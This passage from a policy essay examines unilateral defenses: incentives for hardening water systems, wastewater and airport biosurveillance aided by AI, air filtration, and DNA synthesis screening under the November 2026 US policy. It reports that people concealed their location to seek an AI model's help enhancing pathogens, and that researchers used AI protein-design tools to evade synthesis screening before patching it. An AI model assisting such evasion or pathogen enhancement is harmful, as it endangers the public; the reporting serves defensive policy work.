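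Manual controls and spare equipment need upkeep. A plant that has automated most of its work may no longer employ enough people to run it by hand, and those who remain need practice. A spare controller with the same flaw as the original will fail under the same attack, so the utility has to block the intruder's route before connecting the spare.

### Who pays for protection

Suppose that hardening a water system costs $3 million and prevents $10 million in expected losses. The utility would have lost $1 million of that in repairs and missed sales, and households, businesses and the hospital would have lost the other $9 million. The public as a whole gains $7 million if the utility does the work, but the utility loses $2 million, so it has the same weak incentive as the car owners who bought hidden trackers.

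A government can close this gap in several ways. It can require the work, in which case customers usually pay the $3 million through their bills. It can offer a taxpayer-funded subsidy of slightly more than $2 million, which would make the work worthwhile for the utility. Or it can make the utility liable for its customers' losses, so that the utility faces the whole $10 million and chooses to spend the $3 million itself.

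Mandates are the most direct way to improve security, and they reach utilities that would ignore an offer of money. But inspectors can more easily check whether a utility owns monitoring software than whether anyone looks at it, and some towns can't afford the security staff they need. Subsidies help with staffing only if they continue, because a one-time grant pays for equipment but not for the person who runs it.

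Buterin proposes in *d/acc* that the owner or operator of equipment be liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do something catastrophic. He argues that this would give a very broad group of people a reason to secure their systems. The government also wouldn't have to know which precautions are best, since each owner would look for the cheapest ones that work.

The proposal suits a large cloud company better than a small water utility. Buterin wants liability to fall on parties that can afford to pay, but a utility worth $5 million can't pay $500 million in damages, so it has little reason to care about damages beyond the first $5 million. If a town owns the utility, the residents would be paying compensation to themselves. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the plant before covering it. The rule also wouldn't apply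 to attacks by human hackers such as Volt Typhoon, although the same precautions would work against both human and AI attackers.

Calls for stricter oversight and more funding grew after a series of attacks on American water systems in August 2026, which investigators suspect were the work of groups linked to Iran (Jones, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*). In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky call for stronger defenses at large utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones, and federal support for both. That division makes sense because a large utility can spread the cost of a mandate over a million customers, while a small one may need someone to come and set up the barrier between its networks.

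Rewriting and verifying shared software also needs public money, because no single utility would pay to prove a library correct when thousands of others would use it for free. Wallach notes that there isn't enough funding to rewrite old code. But one government can pay for the work once, as DARPA is doing with TRACTOR, without waiting for other countries to contribute.

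## What can one country's biosurveillance do about an outbreak that starts elsewhere?

A new variant of the Covid virus appeared in the United States in late 2025. Wastewater researchers had detected it in about 20 states before anyone found it in an American patient, the virologist Marc Johnson says in The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). The testing didn't need any foreign government's agreement. But the variant was already spreading in the country, and a warning that comes after a virus arrives is useful only if people can still act on it.

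Biosurveillance has to cover deliberate outbreaks as well as natural ones. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic has reported five cases of people who hid which country they were in and tried to get Claude's help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop some of these people earlier, but surveillance has to detect any outbreaks that screening doesn't prevent.

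### From a sample to an alarm

Infected people shed a virus's genetic material into toilets, and sewers carry it to a treatment plant, where one small sample can represent a whole city. The sample includes people who never see a doctor, but it can't show who is ill. Nasal swabs from travelers or passers-by cover fewer people but work better for some respiratory viruses. Clinics can also send in samples from sick patients who test negative for known diseases.

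A laboratory then extracts the genetic material and examines it in one of three ways, which Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) compare in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*. The cheapest and fastest is PCR, the method behind most Covid laboratory tests. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* likens it to searching a document for one word. PCR is very sensitive, but someone has to choose in advance what to look for. Hybrid capture uses molecular probes to pull out material from a long list of known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in the sample, in short fragments called reads, so it can reveal a pathogen that isn't on any list. It costs more and usually takes at least several days.

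Metagenomic sequencing is expensive because most of the genetic material it reads is irrelevant. In American city sewage, only about one read in 10,000 comes from a virus that infects humans. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers. A laboratory may have to pay for billions of reads to find a few that matter.

### What AI adds

Someone also has to review the suspicious reads. SecureBio, an American nonprofit whose detection project used to be called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, has software that flags a small fraction of reads for experts. As the project grew, even that fraction risked becoming more than they could review. SecureBio (2026) now gives the flagged reads to leading AI models, along with a search tool for known sequences and a set of criteria. The models settle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the experts' work by about 80%.

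A more ambitious plan from IFP, an American think tank, would train one model to learn what normal samples look like and pick out a few hundred unusual sequences a day. A second model would predict the shape of the protein each sequence encodes, because an unfamiliar virus may still use a protein with a familiar shape. An AI agent would then investigate the results and pass anything alarming to a person. Each step looks feasible with current models, but IFP gives no results from a working system.

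Growth is another clue. If infections double every three days, a sequence that turns up in two reads one week should turn up in about ten the next week and 50 the week after. Two reads could be chance, but the same rise in several cities would be hard to attribute to chance, even if nobody recognized the sequence.

Software can also look for signs that people have altered a sequence. SecureBio has built and tested tools for this, though a real alarm would still need investigation. During the 2026 World Cup, the company Biobot used hybrid capture, with probes for more than 3,000 viruses, at 14 sites serving about 14 million people. One site kept detecting rubella. Matus and Harrison (2026) report in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* that the amount stayed flat, whereas an outbreak would have grown or faded, and that the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The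 likely source was a nearby facility that makes rubella products, but Biobot couldn't confirm this because it had no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater.

The evidence is weakest for forecasting. In Houston, Biobot's measurements of the Covid virus closely tracked emergency department visits, but tracking an outbreak is easier than predicting one. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving selected developers and health agencies access to a biology model for tasks including epidemic modeling, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness* (2026). Even a very good model's forecasts would depend on uncertain assumptions about how people will behave once they hear about the outbreak.

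### Who is watching, and who pays

The largest public effort in metagenomic wastewater sequencing is CASPER, a network of SecureBio and several American university laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents the network's first large data release, which covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites over two years. By March 2026 the network had published 1.3 trillion reads that anyone, including scientists in rival countries, can download.

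CASPER once detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, and it had found measles 21 times by March. SecureBio points out that these detections don't show how sensitive the system is, because nobody has counted the cases it missed. The network is also slow, usually taking 14 days from collecting a sample to warning a health department, though its fastest so far is seven. The OpenAI Foundation has granted SecureBio $17.2 million to cut this to three days, mostly through faster transport, automated laboratory work and quicker computing. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* acknowledges that a system able to protect a whole country would need far more money.

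The US government's wastewater system is much bigger but mostly uses PCR. As of June 2026 it had about 1,300 sites covering 144 million people, with 80 sites in California and fewer than five each in Louisiana and Mississippi. It has run mainly on emergency money from the Covid pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance of all kinds from 2020 to 2025, and $155 million in 2026. The president has requested $70 million for 2027. Several states have set aside enough money to continue until at least mid-2027, so the system is more likely to shrink than to disappear.

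Even the old budget was only about a dollar a year per American. RAND, a research organization, estimates that the wastewater system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like Covid, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). If such a pandemic came once in 50 years, that would be worth about $30 per person per year. The cuts would save money in the long run only if the estimate were far too high.

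The CDC also takes anonymous nasal swabs from arriving international travelers who volunteer, and samples wastewater from airplanes. More than a million travelers had taken part by January 2026, according to the CDC (2026). The CDC's budget request for 2027 includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry, so the government is proposing better detection at the border, though with a smaller network inside the country. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport results don't routinely reach the nearest city.

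Europe is at an earlier stage with metagenomics. Britain is developing wastewater detection of emerging pathogens with money from a national security fund, according to its health security agency (UKHSA, 2025). British doctors already use metagenomic tests on a small scale, for instance on travelers who come home with a fever (Cooke, *Preparing for the unknown*). The European Union revised its wastewater law in 2024 to require health and water authorities in each member state to decide together which threats to look for in sewage. Psomopoulos (2026) lists a shortage of skilled staff and the variability of samples among the obstacles to sequencing sewage. Switzerland, outside the EU, already tests sewage for flu, Covid and RSV, and its scientists want to add unknown threats (Euronews, *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic*, 2026).

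### Ten days of warning

Suppose infections double every three days. One system notices the outbreak when 1% of people are infected, and a more sensitive one notices it at 0.1%. The time gained is

doubling time × log₂(later share ÷ earlier share)

Here the later share is ten times the earlier one. Infections take about 3.3 doublings to grow that much, or ten days if they double every three days. If they doubled every six days, the same improvement would gain 20 days.

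Those ten days are fairly cheap. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, estimates that detecting the Covid virus in city sewage takes about $1,000 of sequencing per sample when one person in 1,000 is infected. A virus that is ten times as common needs about a tenth of the sequencing, so detection when 1% of people are infected would cost about $100. The ten days add roughly $900 per sample, or about $94,000 a year for a site that tests twice a week.

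Airplane wastewater is cheaper still. McLaren and his colleagues compared samples from Boston's airport and the city's treatment plant. Human viruses typically made up 13 times as large a share of the material from airplanes, which hasn't traveled through miles of sewer. That lowers the $1,000 to about $75. But the comparison covers only four days at one airport, and a sample from airplanes contains waste from far fewer people, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection.

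IFP estimates that, in a national system, swabs at 20 American airports would cost $44 million a year and catch a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travelers had it. Testing airplane wastewater at six airports would cost another $10 million and catch the virus before 0.04% of travelers had it. These detection estimates come from simulations, and no airport has yet tested them on a new virus.

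Slow laboratory processing can erase all of this benefit. If a technician takes a sample when 0.1% of people are infected and the result arrives 14 days later, infections have by then doubled almost five times, to about 2.5% of people. If the result takes three days, 0.2% are infected when it arrives. SecureBio's planned speedup would therefore save 11 days, slightly more than a tenfold improvement in sensitivity would.

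The table shows what an earlier alarm is worth under two assumptions about what happens next. It counts time from the alarm.

| | Alarm at 0.1% infected | Alarm at 1% infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After two weeks, if nobody reacts | 2.5% | 25% |
| After 100 days, if people immediately slow the doubling time to 30 days | 1% | 10% |

The 25% figure is too high, because an outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect. But the first row shows that an earlier alarm does little good if no one acts on it. The country with the better system gets its alarm ten days earlier and still reaches 25% on the same date.

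### An alarm that nobody acts on

The main argument of *Three reasons early detection interventions are not obviously cost-effective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that officials may be slow to act on an early warning. Scientists announced that they had identified the Covid virus on January 7, 2020. China closed off Wuhan on January 23, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency a week later. Officials can easily take ten days to decide whether to believe a warning, and a trace in sewage may persuade them less than a ward full of patients would.

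The essay also argues that ordinary hospitals notice fast-spreading outbreaks quite soon. In its rough model, a disease as contagious as measles takes about 30 days to put 44 people in hospital, roughly the number of cases China had reported to the WHO by January 3. Surveillance that picks up such a disease on day 10 gains no time if officials need a week to confirm it and hospitals would have raised the alarm on day 15.

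*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Environmental sampling, such as wastewater testing, improved detection most for a virus like the original Covid strain, and less for diseases that spread very easily or made nearly everyone they infected visibly ill.

Two replies to the essay seem fairly strong. One reader pointed out that a fast outbreak also makes each day of warning more valuable, so gaining three days on a disease whose cases double daily prevents as much growth as gaining nine on one whose cases double every three days. The essay also accepts an exception for diseases that spread long before anyone feels ill. HIV can go unnoticed for ten years, and hospitals would raise the alarm about a virus like that far too late, so routine metagenomic surveillance may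 be the only warning.

The third reply is that officials can shorten the week of confirmation by preparing for it. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends following up an unexpected result with a repeat sample and a targeted test. A health department can decide in advance who does these, how strong a signal has to be to require them, and what happens if the second result agrees with the first. During the World Cup, Biobot took less than 12 hours on average to report a worrying result, but health departments then asked how confident they should be and what to tell the public. Matus says she had underestimated this part the most.

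Alarms lead to action when a response already exists. Several American states, including New Mexico and Colorado, have responded to measles detected in sewage by starting vaccination campaigns and sending staff before many patients appeared. Measles is the easy case because a vaccine has been available for decades, whereas everyone would have to wait for a vaccine against a new virus.

### How fast can a vaccine arrive?

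The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Britain authorized the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that meeting the goal would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths in the first year of vaccination.

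Beth Cameron, who built the White House's biodefense office, hopes that AI will make the goal achievable, according to alpha's *Dr. Beth Cameron* (2026). But trials and manufacturing, rather than design, took up most of the time needed for the Covid vaccines. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the genome, and the first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later. AI may help more with an unfamiliar virus, for which nobody knows which part a vaccine should target, and researchers could use it to prepare designs for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. But it can't make volunteers develop immunity faster or let a trial skip the wait to see who falls ill.

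Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late for the outbreak in the example. Infections that start at 0.1% of the population and double every three days would reach most people in about a month. The vaccine is useful only if other measures slow the spread first, as in the second row of the table. An earlier alarm then means that fewer people are infected when those measures begin, and it lets vaccine developers start ten days sooner.

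### Protection from a germ nobody has identified

A vaccine or PCR test has to match a particular pathogen, but a filter removes particles whatever virus they carry. People can therefore install or stockpile filters years before an outbreak and start using them on the day of the alarm. SecureBio considers vaccines "unacceptably slow" and argues for physical measures like these, though the evidence for them is uneven.

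*Respirators* are close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes in. The common N95 type must stop at least 95% of test particles, but in daily life people wear them loosely or take them off to eat, so trials find much smaller effects than laboratory tests do. The largest trial of masks against Covid, in 600 villages in Bangladesh, used simpler surgical and cloth masks. Encouragement and free masks raised mask use from 13% to 42% of people, and in the villages with surgical masks, confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 11%. Because this result reflects only three more people in ten wearing a mediocre mask, it is weak evidence of how well good respirators would protect hospital staff in an emergency. Trials comparing respirators with surgical masks among health workers are also inconclusive.

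Ventilation and air filters don't depend on people remembering to wear something. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared Covid infections in more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found the risk was at least 74% lower in rooms with mechanical ventilation. Only about 300 rooms had it, and schools that can afford ventilation may differ in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller.

Ultraviolet light damages germs in the air. During a measles epidemic in 1941, schools near Philadelphia had ultraviolet lamps high on their classroom walls. About 13% of susceptible children in those classrooms caught measles, compared with 54% in classrooms without lamps. Later trials elsewhere were less successful, possibly because the children also met on school buses. A lamp protects people only in the room where it hangs, so the benefit depends heavily on how many of the places where people gather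 have lamps.

Ordinary germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers have to aim them away from people. *Far-ultraviolet light*, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living skin, so it could shine directly on a crowded room. In a room-sized test chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that it cut live airborne bacteria by about 98%, even though a machine kept releasing more. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need fresh air. Nobody has yet shown comparable reductions in illness among people who live or work under the lamps, and I would trust ventilation more until somebody does.

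These measures don't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects, but within that limit they fit the definition of a unilateral defense very well. A hospital that cleans its air protects its patients from ordinary flu this winter, along with visitors who didn't pay for the equipment. That protection doesn't depend on a rival's honesty, a correct forecast or anyone noticing the outbreak in time.

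AI contributes little here because the work is mostly making and installing equipment. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) worry about this because AI's ability to help with biological attacks may improve much faster than factories can produce protective gear. A country that waits for the alarm before buying will also have to compete with every other country for the same goods. In 2020 many governments restricted mask exports, so a country without a stockpile or its own factories needed other governments' consent to get them.

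### Beyond the border

Arriving travelers give a country some view of outbreaks abroad. If a foreign government is hiding an outbreak, infected people may still board planes, and the country where they land can test the wastewater without that government's cooperation. The results can suggest that a virus came from abroad. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps virus downstream from an international airport. It exactly matched a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use, so it probably came from somebody vaccinated abroad shortly before flying.

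*A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* (Reddy, Tsui and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much warning this could give England and Wales. If airports sampled between a quarter and half of arriving aircraft, they would detect a new respiratory virus 12 to 38 days before testing in intensive care units did. For a virus like the one that causes Covid, the gain was 22 to 26 days, with 22 to 43 times fewer cases at the time of detection. These gains are longer than the ten days in the example, but they come from a model and are measured against a rather late alarm. Confirming that the signal was real would also take up some of the extra time.

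Other kinds of airport sampling have had mixed results. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that flu levels in airport air rose and fell with national flu data, but measurements of the Covid virus didn't match other sources. The virus was in 98% of the air samples, so detecting it gave little information about whether infections were rising or falling.

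Monitoring travelers also can't reveal an outbreak until an infected person flies. In 2014 Ebola spread in Guinea for months before anyone raised the alarm, and about 11,000 people died in the epidemic that followed. Better sensors at American or British airports would probably not have found it in those months, when local health workers might still have contained it. Detecting an outbreak that early requires testing where it starts. A richer country can offer to pay for the testing, but the host government has to allow it.

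The WHO's pandemic hub in Berlin aims to detect health threats anywhere within 24 hours by 2030, according to Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* (2026). The hub relies on countries to report what they find and can't force them to share samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in 2025 left the rules for sharing samples and the resulting benefits to a later annex because governments disagreed about them.

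A pathogen's genome from an airplane's wastewater would be enough to begin designing a vaccine, but it wouldn't show how many infected people die, which age groups are most at risk or which existing drugs help. Doctors where the outbreak began may know all of this weeks earlier, and if their government keeps it secret, other countries will have to learn it from their own first patients.

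## Does DNA synthesis screening work if only some suppliers take part?

DNA synthesis screening could prevent some deliberate outbreaks, whereas wastewater testing can help only after people are infected. Any company that sells synthetic DNA can start screening its orders without waiting for a rival to agree. But a customer it turns away can try another supplier, so the protection depends on how many suppliers screen and whether customers can tell which ones do.

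### How a supplier checks an order

Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests. A researcher sends a supplier the sequence she wants, written with one letter for each *nucleotide* (the building block of DNA), and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002, scientists spent $300,000 building a poliovirus genome from scratch. The material would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

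A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each one with a list of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA letters and the protein they encode. The supplier also checks whether the customer and the institution are genuine and have a plausible reason to want the sequence. If the software finds a match, a person reviews it alongside the customer checks and decides whether to make the DNA. Some matches are innocent, as when the CDC built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test treatments more quickly.

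Two careful suppliers can still disagree about an order, because no government has published a detailed enough list of dangerous sequences. A voluntary consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and regulators could adopt its work.

Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common protocol, but Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He points out that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, which a less careful competitor may then win. Nearly all of the benefit goes to the public, so suppliers have only a weak incentive to screen, as water utilities do to pay for protecting their customers.

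### One supplier among 200

IFP counts about 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. Suppose only one of them screens orders, and it catches 90% of the dangerous ones. A malicious buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 1 in 200 chance of choosing that company, so screening would stop him less than half a percent of the time.

If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders, screening stops a buyer who picks a supplier at random in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. With the same software and the same suppliers taking part, a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them, and screening never stops him.

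Hirshleifer's classification of public goods helps explain the difference. When buyers don't know which suppliers screen, each supplier that starts screening makes everyone a little safer. But when buyers do know, everyone's safety depends on the least careful supplier, just as an area's flood protection depends on its lowest dyke.

The 72% also applies to only one attempt. A buyer who keeps trying at random has a 37% chance of failing three times in a row, and if he never gives up, he will eventually succeed. Suppliers therefore have to report the orders they refuse, so that the buyer risks arrest by trying again. The last column of this table assumes that after each refusal, half of the buyers give up or get caught and the rest try again.

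| Suppliers that screen | Buyers stopped, one attempt | Buyers stopped, repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
| 80% | 72% | 56% |
| 100% | 90% | 82% |

When buyers can make repeated attempts, raising coverage stops more of them if coverage is already high. Going from 20% to 50% stops another 19% of buyers, and going from 50% to 80% stops another 27%. If buyers get only one attempt, every ten-point increase stops the same share of them.

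### Where the 80% target comes from

Sentinel Bio and the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande built a more detailed model along these lines. The buyer in their model may lose his nerve before ordering. If he orders, he may find a supplier that doesn't screen, either by luck or because he can identify one, or he may choose one whose screening fails. If a supplier catches him, it may report him to the police. If he is still free and willing, he tries again.

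In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, but the benefits grow rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP recommends aiming for 80%, which it calls "more of a target than a threshold". It expects 75% to be far better than 30%, and 85% to be better still.

Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It has three other targets for the same year. In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern. A malicious buyer shouldn't be able to easily work out which suppliers might let an order through. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and with little trouble. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, repeated all four targets in November.

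The general pattern of the model's results is more trustworthy than any exact percentage. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how many would-be attackers a refusal would deter, or how many the police would catch. If most refused buyers tried again, 80% coverage would achieve much less than IFP hopes.

IFP supports its argument with Lojack, a hidden car tracker that sharply reduced theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. This is good evidence that uncertainty deters people, but it doesn't fit the finding that screening achieves almost nothing at 10% or 20% coverage. The difference may be that car thieves steal repeatedly. If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 100 cars has about an 87% chance of taking at least one that is tracked. Somebody who needs only one or two successful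 DNA orders runs a much smaller risk, so screening needs far higher coverage to deter them equally well.

Full participation can also look closer than it is. About 80% of the industry had joined the consortium by 2024, according to a podcast transcript on Podchaser, but that figure probably measures sales, whereas IFP counts companies. If a few large suppliers make most of the world's synthetic DNA, they can account for 80% of the market while most small suppliers don't screen at all. A malicious buyer can order from a small supplier as easily as from a large one. Members of the consortium also only promise to screen, and IFP reports that several unpublished studies found screening across the industry too weak to stop a determined buyer.

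### The American policy of November 2026

The United States has been moving from promises towards rules. Its 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but suppliers could vouch for themselves. On November 5, 2026 the White House replaced it with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what it requires. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.)

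Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a service that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening services and the suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

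Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

The policy also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so that no supplier normally sees the order. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt and may stay in use for years. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. There aren't many benchtop synthesizers yet, and IFP argues that building checks into new models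 now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. But nobody seems to work full-time on securing these machines, according to Monrad and colleagues.

The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. About 75% of American life sciences research receives federal money, according to the Center for Health Security (2025), so the rules will reach most legitimate researchers. But malicious buyers can pay with their own money, and the policy affects them only if suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers screen everyone else's too. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will, but nothing requires it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

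The policy also conflicts with IFP's advice. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish its list of certified suppliers, but IFP warns that such lists help malicious buyers decide whom to avoid. Suppose that 80 of 100 suppliers screen and 60 of those are on the list. A buyer who avoids the list chooses among 40 suppliers, half of which screen, and his chance of being stopped falls from 72% to 45%. The government can't keep the list secret, because honest researchers need to know where they may buy. A law that made every supplier screen would ease the conflict, because absence from the list would no longer suggest that a supplier was careless.

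Congress has two bipartisan bills on screening, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Senate bill, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would add audits and realistic tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the session that starts in January 2027. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

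The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on their competitors, so their support is partly self-interested, but it suggests that they can afford to screen.

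A law would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future president can revise. Either one needs money to work. NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the agency will get enough to do so much so quickly.

### Suppliers in other countries

Other governments are also moving toward screening requirements. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, even though the rest of the package would mostly loosen regulation. Britain named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. IFP credits China's leading suppliers with significant voluntary steps but describes no legal requirement there.

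China matters most for coverage because it has about 33% of the world's gene-length suppliers, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. If every supplier outside China screened, coverage would reach only 67%. To reach 80%, about 26 of China's roughly 66 suppliers would have to screen as well. If every supplier in China, the United States and the European Union screened but no others did, coverage would be only 69%, so reaching 80% also requires some suppliers elsewhere.

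This makes screening less unilateral than repairing software or filtering a hospital's air. A country can require its own suppliers to screen, but a virus built abroad can still cross its borders. The Chinese suppliers don't need a treaty to take part, though. They can screen to protect their reputations or, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests, to keep access to American customers.

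Partial coverage is useful in the meantime. At 67% coverage and a 90% detection rate, screening would stop a buyer who doesn't know which suppliers screen about 60% of the time. That rate would drop if buyers could assume that no Chinese supplier screens, so even scattered voluntary screening in China makes the rules elsewhere more effective.

### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Most screening software looks for sequences similar to those of known threats. But proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and do similar jobs, and AI design tools can suggest such alternatives. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, working only on computers, used open-source AI tools to redesign harmful proteins and ran the results through suppliers' screening software, which missed thousands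 of them.

The team, led by Microsoft researchers, included people from DNA companies and developers of screening software. These defenders found the weakness first, and they wrote and installed patches before publishing. The patches greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to work like the originals.

A protein design that looks right on a computer may still not work in a cell. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* by making redesigned versions of harmless proteins. The results suggest the design tools weren't yet good enough to disguise a protein from the patched screening software and also keep it working.

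*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test, using shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of four patched programs still worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the length at which NSTM-6 begins to require screening. Newer versions of the other two also improved. But the test used only designs that most of the programs had already caught at full length, so it doesn't show how many other designs they would miss.

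These results are reassuring about the design tools the researchers tested, but the results will soon be out of date. Monrad and colleagues warn that, given what AI agents can do, many screening procedures may already be inadequate without further patches. They also think that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. Shorter pieces are harder to judge because they contain less information, and up to five times as many companies make them.

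One long-term answer is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins because they are easier to recognize than a pathogen's more complicated functions. Wittmann and his colleagues found no such system ready for everyday use.

Google DeepMind is trying to make safe designs easier to recognize. In September, *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a watermark for AI-designed proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and at many points in the chain more than one amino acid would work. The design tool chooses among them so that they form a hidden pattern, which a supplier with the right key can detect. In laboratory tests on three target proteins, watermarked designs worked as well as unmarked ones, according to *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders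 without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The watermark shows which tool produced a design but doesn't show whether the design is harmless. It is reassuring only if the tool has good safeguards, as NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* points out. A missing watermark means very little while most design tools don't add one. For now, SynthID Bio is a proof of concept. It would most likely help suppliers approve legitimate orders faster, leaving their reviewers more time for the doubtful ones.

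### Cost, privacy and other routes to a pathogen

Some suppliers doubt that the danger justifies the trouble of screening, since nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA in an attack. This may be partly because building a virus takes skill. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models didn't help much with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but the people who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Today's models are far more capable, so the lack of past attacks is becoming weaker evidence of safety.

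Screening is also getting cheaper. Free software can already check sequences, so most of the expense comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study in which each customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI, which was at least as accurate. On a $70 order from a new customer, the cost of the check would fall from 20% of the price to less than 2%. A shared credential could reduce it further by letting researchers prove their identity once instead of separately to each supplier.

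The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimate that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits, for a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefits are much less certain than the costs because they depend on how many pandemics screening would prevent.

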